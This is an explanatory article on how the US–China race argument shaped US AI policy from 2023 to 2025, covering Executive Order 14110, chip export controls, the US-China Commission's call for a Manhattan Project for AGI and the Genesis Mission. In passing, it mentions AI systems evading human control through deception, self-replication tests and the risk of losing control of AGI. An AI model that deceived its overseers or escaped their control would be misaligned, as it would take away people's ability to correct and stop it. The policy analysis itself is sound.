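# The US–China race argument and the turn of US federal AI policy toward acceleration, 2023–2025

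## The race argument and US federal AI policy before 2025

The race argument is the claim that the United States must develop or deploy artificial intelligence faster because China will otherwise do so first. American officials, executives and advisers often made this argument between late 2023 and the end of 2025, while federal AI policy moved from reporting requirements and safety testing toward faster construction, fewer rules and more electricity. A commission that Congress created had already made the argument in 2021, and President Joe Biden's administration relied on parts of it when restricting chip sales to China in 2022 and 2023 and when telling national security agencies to adopt AI in 2024.

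Biden also signed the main federal measure on AI safety of those years, Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order), on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The federal government was therefore concerned about China both when Biden required safety testing and when Trump rescinded the order that required it, partly because people who speak of a race do not all mean the same race.

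### Four contests under one name

The word "race" covers at least four contests: to be first to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks), to spread AI through the economy, to gain military advantage, and to sell the technology that other countries adopt. Speakers seldom distinguish between them. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group that grew out of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's work on AI and national security, published its first report in September 2022. In the announcement, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), Nadia Schadlow, an adviser to the group, described China in a single sentence as an ideological opponent, an economic competitor, a technology peer and a military rival.

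The belief that speed is especially valuable in the contest over AGI rests on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect AI systems to become good enough to carry out AI research themselves, after which progress would compound and even a small lead would grow. They expect the leader to use that lead to develop new weapons and defenses, and eventually to be able to disarm any rival easily. The doctrine also assumes that the people who run such a system can keep it under control. People who doubt that assumption see little benefit in coming first, and those who expect AI to automate work without upsetting the military balance see an ordinary commercial advantage.

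The other three contests have no comparable finish line, and a country can lead in one while it trails in another:

- On building AGI, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that Chinese language models were at best comparable to those of second-tier US laboratories. In the same chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, he noted that China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in ten years as the whole United States possessed. The country with the better models was the slower builder of the power stations that larger models would need.
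- On economic use, he observed that Yi-34B, a Chinese model, seemed to have essentially the same architecture as Llama 2, which Meta had released openly. A country can put a published design to work in its offices and factories without having invented it.
- On military advantage, the United States had the leading laboratories in 2021, yet the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence still had to urge the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to become "AI-ready" by 2025, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported.
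- On exports, the Chinese company Huawei became the world's largest seller of telecommunications network equipment while it still depended on foreign technology for its best chips.

These positions also shift. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the performance gap between US and Chinese models from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If the gap is that small, the other three contests depend less on which country has the best model than on how each country uses its models, arms itself with them and sells them.

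### From the 2021 commission to "Situational Awareness"

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt, through a 2018 defense bill. Its members approved their final report on 1 March 2021. The fifteen commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). They warned that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change. "[W]e must win the AI competition," they wrote, as quoted in The Washington Times (2021).

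NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commission's summary of one chapter, says that world leadership goes to the country with the most resilient and productive economic base. That claim is more about the spread of technology than about any single invention. The commission's remedy was largely public money. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commissioners called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment" and envisioned federal spending in the hundreds of billions. Jodi Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that they thought the United States could compete with China without ending joint research or all technology trade.

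Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a book-length manuscript published on 4 June 2024, focused the race argument on AGI and claimed that more was at stake. He argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could follow quickly, after which billions of automated researchers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years won a ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He wrote that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, perhaps even against a nuclear deterrent.

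He forecast that "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognized what AGI meant, it could outbuild the United States in power and chips and steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He did not claim that Beijing was already making an all-out attempt to build AGI. He thought an arms-control treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage.

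Situational Awareness also contains a safety argument that many later users of the race argument dropped. Aschenbrenner expected that developers might need to pause for six months at a critical point, or to divert much of their computing power to controlling the new systems. He argued that they could do this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one, so the purpose of being ahead was partly to have time for caution.

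The argument depends almost entirely on the speed of the transition. The Gulf War shows what a lead of decades can do, but a lead of one or two years is equivalent only if AI compresses decades of research into that time. Kannegieter (2024), reviewing the manuscript for Lawfare, objected that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Someone who rejects the 2027 date can still worry about Chinese competition in the other three contests, but no longer has the same reason to treat a delay of a few months as a possible catastrophe.

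### What the 2023 order required

Most of the 2023 order instructs federal agencies, although it is remembered as regulation of AI companies. The duties on companies are in section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). There Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting requirements within 90 days under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

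The requirements applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirements covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

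A company above the reporting threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, the security around them, who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), and how it protected those weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behavior. Until official testing guidance existed, this meant the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence operations and self-replication.

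Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with fast internal networking. At that speed, a cluster would take a little under twelve days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

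Section 4.2 imposed reporting duties, but it set no safety standard that a model had to pass and gave no official the power to stop a release. It also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, though these rules would not be binding until an agency made them final.

The reporting duties for models and clusters take up one page of the 36-page order, and the rest of its safety program assigned work to federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards body within the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing that developers could use. The Department of Energy was to build tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The White House budget office had to issue guidance requiring agencies to appoint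 chief AI officers and to follow minimum practices, such as testing for discrimination and continuous monitoring, wherever their own use of AI affected people's rights or safety. That guidance bound private firms only indirectly, when they sold to the government. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying primarily to government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

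Biden wrote in the order that the rapid advance of AI "compels the United States to lead", and he promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". He did not mention China in the order's statement of purpose, its eight guiding principles or its reporting rules.

### China in Biden's chip controls and security memorandum

The administration discussed China much more when it dealt with chips. On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a Special Competitive Studies Project summit, four days after the project released its report. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described earlier policy as staying "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies. For advanced logic and memory chips, he replaced that aim with "as large of a lead as possible". He coupled the new aim with public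 investment in American chipmaking and easier immigration for scientists.

Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applied the change to export controls. The rules required licenses to sell China advanced computing chips or supercomputer components, and restricted the tools and American expertise that Chinese factories could use. The bureau would by default refuse licenses for Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometers or below with modern transistor designs. The bureau's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), cited weapons development, surveillance of Chinese citizens and Beijing's goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

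The bureau tightened the controls on 17 October 2023. To stop manufacturers from designing around the limits, it replaced a test based on how fast chips exchange data with one based on performance density. It also extended the license requirement to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they bought the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) again gives a mainly military rationale. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the goal more broadly to reporters, as limiting access to chips that could "fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence" (quoted in Axios, *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China*, 2023). Thirteen days later, Biden assigned her department to collect safety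 reports from American AI developers.

The chip controls apply only half of the race argument. They are based on the premise that a lead over China matters, but they are meant to secure that lead by slowing China down, and they do not require American companies to build anything faster.

On 24 October 2024, Biden came closer to the full race argument in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the 2023 order had called for. He wrote that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not adopt AI with "responsible speed". He told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists, protect developers from foreign spies and streamline permits for AI infrastructure and its power supply. He issued a separate order on AI infrastructure and power in January 2025.

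The memorandum's opening sections on policy and objectives refer to competitors without naming them. On the day of its release, Sullivan named China in a speech at the National Defense University that covered both export and military competition. He said China was using AI to repress its population and spread misinformation, and that the directive would help offer alternatives to developing economies, according to Reuters' *US concerned about China's use of AI* (2024). On the military side, he warned that without faster deployment the United States would be "squandering our hard-earned lead", FedScoop reported.

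Yet the same memorandum enlarged the government's role in safety testing. It made the AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST, the main federal contact for developers and told Commerce to build a lasting capacity for voluntary pre-release testing of frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems' ability to act autonomously. Biden's stated reason was that testing infrastructure would be essential to "preserving United States AI leadership". An official had described the policy the day before, in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), as meant to keep an edge over rivals while building effective safeguards.

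By the end of 2024, people who agreed that the United States had to stay ahead of China had used that premise to support public research spending, chip controls, immigration, tighter laboratory security, faster military adoption and safety testing. The premise supports deregulation only with further assumptions. Abiri identifies and rejects three: that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow developers substantially, and that racing without those rules leaves the country more secure. The narrowing gap between US and Chinese models is evidence against the first. His case against the second is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules. The way carmakers respond to emissions standards may not predict how AI laboratories would respond to safety rules.

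### Three questions for each decision

The race premise fits so many policies that citing it in a speech reveals little about why a government chose one of them. The same three questions therefore apply to each decision from 2025: whether China was the stated reason, whether the concern about China came before officials settled on the decision, and whether other motives, such as ideology, commercial pressure or a campaign promise, would have been enough to produce it.

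Officials' statements bear mainly on the first question, and they are imperfect evidence even there. The law shapes what officials say. Commerce issued the chip controls under a statute that lets it restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, so it had to give reasons of that kind whatever its other motives. Biden likewise tied safety reports to national defense because he was relying on the Defense Production Act. The audience matters too, as the difference between the memorandum's opening sections and Sullivan's speech to future military leaders suggests. Some speakers also stand to gain from the argument. Abiri argues that the race story persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple message. The 2021 commission that called for heavy federal spending on AI included executives of firms that sold computing services. These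 pressures give speakers reasons to cite China even where China did not decide the matter, though they don't make the argument false or its users insincere.

The answers to all three questions suggest that the race argument shaped the 2022 chip controls. Officials named China throughout. The Commerce Department had announced its review of China policy in July, before Sullivan's speech and the October rules. The controls also went against the obvious commercial motive, because they cost American chipmakers sales. The answers for the 2023 order are nearly the opposite. Biden did not name China in its statement of purpose, and the fraud, discrimination, job losses and security risks he listed there were reason enough to act. The memorandum is harder to judge. Much of its urgency came from rivalry, but the 2023 order had already required Biden's staff to write it, and the armed forces and intelligence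 agencies had their own reasons to want better software.

The third question is usually the hardest to answer, since nobody can rerun a decision with one motive removed. The most informative cases are those where concern about China conflicted with another strong interest, as it did over chip sales in 2022. Where both favored the same choice, the public record can show that the race argument was available and useful to decision-makers, but rarely that they would have chosen differently without it.

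## The US-China Commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the US-China Commission, or USCC), an advisory body, released its yearly report to Congress on 19 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. The first of its 32 recommendations asked Congress to start a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (USCC, *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations*, 2024). The program would aim at a single capability, whereas Schmidt's commission had asked in 2021 for tens of billions of dollars for AI research in general.

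Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security and to propose laws, according to USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). The commissioners cannot spend money, sign contracts or give orders to agencies, but Congress sometimes takes up their ideas. In ChinaTalk's interview *The China Commission's Report*, Commissioner Michael Kuiken, a former national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, said the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology firms, came from the Commission.

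All 12 members voted to approve the 2024 report as a whole, including its second key recommendation, which was to end duty-free entry for parcels worth less than $800 bought through online marketplaces. The transmittal letter in USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) records that they approved that year's report unanimously too. The 2024 vote therefore shows that no commissioner, Republican or Democratic, objected to the AGI project strongly enough to oppose the report, but the twelve may not have separately concluded that the United States should race.

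### Contracts and the DX rating

The commissioners listed two actions for Congress. One was to give the executive branch funding and "broad multiyear contracting authority" for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Congress normally appropriates money a year at a time, but a large data center and its power supply can take several years to build. A company is more willing to start building if the government can commit to paying for the later years.

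The commissioners named no sum, no deadline and no agency to run the project. Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that they had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also worked through contracts with industry. Both did, but the Army directed the Manhattan Project, owned its main plants and kept its results secret. The commissioners did not settle whether the government would own an AGI that its contractors built, or whether the contractors could sell access to it. Without those terms, the proposal could have led to anything from a secret weapons program to a very large purchase of cloud services.

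The other action was for the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX rating" to items in what the commissioners called the artificial intelligence ecosystem. The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the government uses to move its orders ahead of a supplier's other business. The system is based on the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used a year earlier to require safety reports from AI developers.

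Orders under the system are rated either DO, which covers most military orders, or DX, which the Pentagon reserves for a small number of programs of the highest national priority. A supplier must fill DX orders before DO orders, and DO orders before unrated ones, regardless of which customer ordered first. It generally must accept a rated order even if it has already promised the goods to a customer with a lower rating, and it cannot charge more for the rated order. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers when it orders parts.

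Suppose a factory can make ten large electrical transformers in a year. A power company has ordered eight, and a military program with a DO rating has ordered two. A contractor for the AGI project then orders six under a DX rating. The factory must build the contractor's six first and the military program's two next. That leaves two for the power company, which has to wait for the other six even though it ordered before the contractor.

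A DX rating moves an order ahead of others without adding capacity, so it works best when few programs have it. The Commission wanted it for the whole AI ecosystem, which could plausibly include chips, memory, cooling equipment and transformers. If every large AI developer held DX orders, the rating would no longer put one developer ahead of another. Suppliers would rank those orders by delivery date, and the delays would fall on everyone outside the program, including power companies and other parts of the armed forces.

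Neither action concerns safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead over China partly to give developers time for caution. The commissioners adopted the race argument and the wartime analogy, but they proposed no tests, no point at which the project should stop, and no way to decide whether a system was too dangerous to switch on.

### Kuiken's case for acting before the evidence arrives

Kuiken has said that he proposed the idea to the other commissioners himself. In the interview with Axios, he recalled warning them that China's progress could surprise the United States at any moment. He said the country should not rely on the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Everyone seemed to him to be heading toward AGI, and he thought it critical that the United States get there first.

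The interviewer had asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had come close to the best American systems in January 2025. Kuiken already held his view before R1 was released. The text of the 2024 report was current as of 11 October, three months earlier. R1 supported his warning about surprise, but it did not show that the Chinese government was directing a program to reach AGI, because a private laboratory can release a strong model without such a program.

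Kuiken's job also explains some of his readiness to act early. He told ChinaTalk that members of Congress deal with the most immediate problems, while the Commission looks further ahead. Evidence is usually thinner for distant dangers than for present ones, so an advisory body that waited for proof could give little early warning.

When the interviewer asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He added that the country would have to confront risks along the way. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead than about a lack of regulation. Kuiken addressed who should hold an AGI that can be controlled, but the question was about losing control, and in that case it matters much less which government paid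 for the system.

### Lovely's critique

On the day the Commission published its report, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commissioners had not shown that a race existed. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The report described China's wish to lead in AI and to withstand American restrictions, but he found nothing to show that Beijing was deliberately trying to build AGI. He did not claim that China wasn't trying, but he argued that the commissioners would have published solid evidence if they had it.

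Leland Miller, another commissioner, later described a process that should have caught this. He said in the ChinaTalk interview that staff often told commissioners that the evidence would not support a claim, and he called the finished report evidence-based. That may be true of most of the report, but Lovely's search suggests that the leading recommendation of 2024 did not meet the same standard, at least in public. Unpublished evidence may exist, because the Commission also received classified briefings and puts some of what it learns into a classified annex. The public cannot weigh such evidence, and Kuiken did not cite any when he explained his reasoning to Axios.

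Lovely's second complaint was about the definition of AGI. The commissioners described it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equals people in every domain would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. This matters because the program is meant to pay contractors until they reach a goal. The Manhattan Project's engineers could test whether they had succeeded by setting off a bomb, but under the Commission's definition, officials could not tell whether a system that matched a good lawyer or physicist had completed the project or left most of the work undone.

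He also listed technical mistakes. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a closed model, although OpenAI is a company. These mistakes suggest that no one with technical knowledge read the draft closely, and they weaken confidence in the commissioners' judgment that a crash program could reach AGI. They have no bearing on what the Chinese government intends.

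Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the Americans had dozens. The comparison is imperfect, because the commissioners argued that China might surprise the United States and did not claim that it was already ahead. But it bears on Kuiken's advice about intelligence, because new intelligence corrected the missile gap error, and a government that decides not to wait for intelligence is less likely to find out that it is wrong.

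### Does the precaution justify a race?

Lovely's findings undermine Helberg's factual claim. They weaken Kuiken's argument less, because it does not depend on China racing. It requires only a real chance that China could reach AGI first without warning, and a loss from coming second large enough to justify preparing for that chance.

The history of the Manhattan Project offers some support for acting under uncertainty. The United States began the project partly from fear of a German bomb, with poor information about how far German scientists had got. If the fear had been justified, waiting for proof would have wasted years. In late 1944, Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The project continued, and the United States used the weapon against Japan, which had not been the reason for starting. This suggests that a crash program may not stop when the fear behind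 it turns out to be mistaken.

Insurance makes sense only if it costs much less than the loss it covers and buying it does not make the loss more likely. The Commission's project is doubtful on both counts. It would have required public money, its DX orders would have delayed other customers, and developers might have given up some caution to move faster. An official American race to AGI would also give Chinese leaders a reason to start or accelerate their own program. The size of that effect is uncertain, but anyone making a precautionary argument has to account for it, and Kuiken did not mention it in the interview.

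The extra protection would also have been smaller than the wartime comparison implies, because American companies were already spending heavily on AI. *Two Loops* (Ngor Luong, 2026), a working paper from the Commission's staff, cited estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Bank of America's estimate for China was higher, at up to $98 billion. No private company in 1942 was going to build an atomic bomb without the government, but several in 2024 were trying to build AGI without a federal program, so the government had to consider what its money would add.

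The larger problem is that Kuiken applied precaution inconsistently. He wanted the country to act against a Chinese breakthrough before there was evidence of one, but he expected to confront the risks of AGI itself along the way. Losing control of AGI is also uncertain, and it too could come with little warning and do great harm. If the severity of a possible loss is reason enough to act without proof, it also supports setting tests and stopping rules before the race starts.

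The remaining argument is a good case for preparation. The government can learn more about Chinese laboratories, protect American model weights from theft and arrange contracts it could activate quickly, all of which would be useful whether or not China is racing. The case for "racing to and acquiring" AGI also depends on the dominance doctrine, which holds that even a short lead would be decisive and that the leader could control what it built. The commissioners assumed both claims in making their recommendation, without arguing for either.

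US intelligence agencies eventually gave a public view of China's ambitions in their March 2026 annual threat assessment. They judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. A government can pursue that aim through factories, exports and weapons without a crash program for AGI. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

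### What happened to the recommendation

Congress did not establish the project in 2025. When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios in February, legislators were occupied with a large tax and spending bill. The version Trump signed in July gave the Department of Energy $150 million to develop "transformational artificial intelligence models" for science, but it did not set a goal of reaching AGI. Congress addressed AGI more directly in the defense policy act of December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study AI systems more advanced than any then in use, including AGI, and how to adopt and govern them.

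A year later, in November 2025, the Commission published 28 recommendations, and the public text of USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) does not mention AGI. The top recommendation was to create an economic statecraft body that would combine the export control and sanctions offices now spread across the Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense departments. The commissioners wanted this body to report to a single cabinet official or the president and to have closer access to intelligence about evasion.

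The Commission's 2025 proposals on AI were mainly about chips and robots. It asked Congress to require tracking technology in export-controlled chips, and to let Chinese customers rent computing power above a certain threshold through the cloud instead of buying the hardware. It also wanted a federal task force on autonomous systems, which it called the physical embodiment of AI. The export proposals were meant to slow China down, as Biden's chip controls had been, whereas in 2024 the Commission had wanted to speed up American development of one decisive technology.

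The second of the Commission's ten key recommendations for 2025 is classified. Its public entry on the USCC's *Recommendations* page mentions only a discussion of "U.S.-China advanced technology competition" in a classified annex. The commissioners may have dropped the AGI project or moved some form of it into the annex.

In 2025 the commissioners applied the reasoning behind their AGI proposal to quantum computing as well. They called for a "Quantum First" national goal by 2030, to secure an American lead in quantum computers for codebreaking, drug discovery and materials science. The Commission wrote that for this purpose it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum machines able to break codes, and is probably hiding its most advanced work. This repeats Kuiken's argument more carefully. The commissioners acknowledged that they were making a presumption, gave a date, and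 identified a specific harm, since such a machine could defeat encryption now in wide use. The weakness is that a lack of evidence could not count against the presumption, because secrecy would explain it.

By March 2026 the Commission's staff was describing a different contest. Luong repeated the 2024 definition of AGI, including its contradiction, but also described a Chinese idea of "general AI" directed at goals such as manufacturing productivity. She argued that China seeks to lead through wide adoption and constant revision of openly available models, and that data from factories and robots could give it an advantage that American companies cannot easily copy. She left open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or adopted it because it lacks chips. If she is right, an American AGI project would give the United States a lead in only one of the contests that matter to the Commission,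 and would do little about robots or the spread of Chinese models abroad.

Kuiken's emphasis had changed too. Speaking to Reuters that month about embodied AI, which operates robots and other machines, he said the significant deployment gap between the United States and China was compounding, according to Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!*.

The Commission issued its next report, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), on 18 November 2026, with Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. The technology chapters cover data and China's attempt to control the "AI stack", from silicon wafers to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the 30 recommendations, does not mention AGI. It describes security reviews for certain uses of Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and a rule that would require companies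 selling advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales did not take manufacturing capacity from American users. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), relying on CNBC's reporting, states that the commissioners also judged the gap in computing power to be still significant, mainly because of American export controls.

The proposal's chief advocate had risen to the second-highest post on the Commission, while the proposal had disappeared from its public priorities. The Commission's silence on AGI doesn't show that the commissioners changed their minds, since advisory bodies seldom repeat every recommendation. But they had two more opportunities to put the project at the top of the public list and chose other items both times.

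### The Genesis Mission

Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project, a year after the Commission did. On 24 November 2025, he signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort to apply AI to scientific research, and described its urgency and ambition as comparable to those of the wartime project. He assigned the work to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories partly grew out of the Manhattan Project.

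The order is more about using AI than inventing a new kind of AI. Trump directed the department to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and automated laboratories into one platform. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that propose and test hypotheses. The priority fields include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials, quantum science and semiconductors. The department says it aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

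Trump gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computing resources and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. In February 2026, the department published a list of 26 challenges.

The order provided no new money and made the work depend on what Congress appropriated. In December 2025, the department announced investments of more than $320 million, some of which probably came from the $150 million in July's law. In March 2026, it invited research teams to apply for a further $293 million. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's prices, so the investments announced in December were roughly one percent of its cost.

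| | The Commission's AGI project | The Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach AGI first | Speed up scientific discovery with AI |
| Agency | None named to run it; the Secretary of Defense would assign the DX rating | Department of Energy and its national laboratories |
| Deadlines | None | 60 days for a list of challenges, 270 days for a first demonstration |
| Money | Multiyear funding, no sum given | No new money in the order; more than $320 million announced in December 2025 and a $293 million call in March 2026 |
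| Role of companies | Contractors building toward AGI, with priority over suppliers' other customers | Partners supplying models, chips and computing; 24 organizations signed agreements in December 2025 |
| Position in 2026 | No program; AGI absent from the public recommendations of 2025 | 26 challenges published, research funding open to applicants |

The Genesis Mission does not carry out the Commission's proposal. Trump did not ask the department to build AGI, and he did not use the order to give AI suppliers a DX rating. The mission could still contribute to the outcome the Commission wanted. AI agents that run experiments may also help to improve AI, and the companies that signed agreements with the department include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all develop frontier models.

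### How much of this was about China?

The Commission's recommendation mentions racing and American leadership but doesn't name China. It hardly needed to, since Congress had created the Commission to study China, and Kuiken and Helberg both cited China when defending the idea. The Commission had already worried about Chinese technology for years, and it finished the text before Trump won the presidential election and before DeepSeek released R1, so neither event can explain the recommendation.

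The race argument very probably produced the recommendation, because the Commission has no mandate to recommend an AI project except as part of competition with China. Leading AI and cloud companies stood to gain from the contracts, and Aschenbrenner had made AGI a fashionable subject in Washington that summer, but neither would have been enough without the race argument. The recommendation had little effect on policy, since Congress did not adopt the project and the Commission stopped promoting it in public.

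The Genesis Mission is nearly the reverse case. It took effect at once, and Trump justified it partly by citing a race for technological dominance, again without naming China in the order. The timing fits the race argument, because R1 had alarmed Washington ten months earlier, but it fits other explanations equally well. The Department of Energy had proposed a large program of AI for science, energy and security in 2024, under Biden, and its laboratories wanted the computing power for their own research. Those motives would probably have produced a similar program without China, perhaps with less money and a less warlike name.

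## Whether China was racing toward AGI

Kuiken's case for an AGI project required only a real chance that China would build AGI first. The size of that chance depends on whether "China" means its government or its companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have said they are trying to build AGI. The government wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its two main AI plans are about research and widespread use of AI, and neither contains a target for AGI.

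### The plans of 2017 and 2025

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. It wanted China to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The economic targets for that year are an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). The plan lists general AI among theoretical topics for basic research, but the State Council set no date or level of performance for it.

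The "AI Plus" policy followed in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, but does not mention AGI. The State Council wanted AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, so China could meet both without building a more capable model than it had in 2025.

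In 2017 the State Council told ministries and local governments to support basic research, chips, shared research platforms and training. In 2025 it put more emphasis on AI's users and the computing power, data and open-source software they would need. Neither document is a budget, and the spending is scattered across many programs. Two months before AI Plus, RAND listed an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, a national network to pool computing power from public and private data centers, and laboratories backed by local governments. Private companies still produced most of the growth, and RAND called the government's allocation of AI chips among them inefficient. If the government had put AGI first, it would probably have sent those scarce chips to its strongest laboratory.

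The best evidence that China was racing toward AGI dates from April 2023, when the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Communist Party, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it the next month. The Chinese term can mean AGI in the American sense, but it can also mean general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months before the Politburo's statement. The statement therefore shows that the leadership was interested in the technology, but not which kind it meant. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for China to master core AI technologies, which would make it less dependent on American suppliers whatever kind of AI it wanted to build.

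### What the companies said they wanted

Chinese developers have been much more direct. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese laboratory Z.ai (also called Zhipu), replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

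Such statements also help attract researchers and investors. Hindustan Times notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and other small laboratories make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money. But OpenAI has the same incentives, and few people conclude that it isn't trying to build AGI. It seems fair to believe the Chinese companies about their goal and to ask what means they have to reach it.

Chinese AI has much less money behind it than American AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined earnings of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The investment figures leave out state funds,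 which matter more in China, but including the $8.2 billion start-up fund would not have narrowed the gap much.

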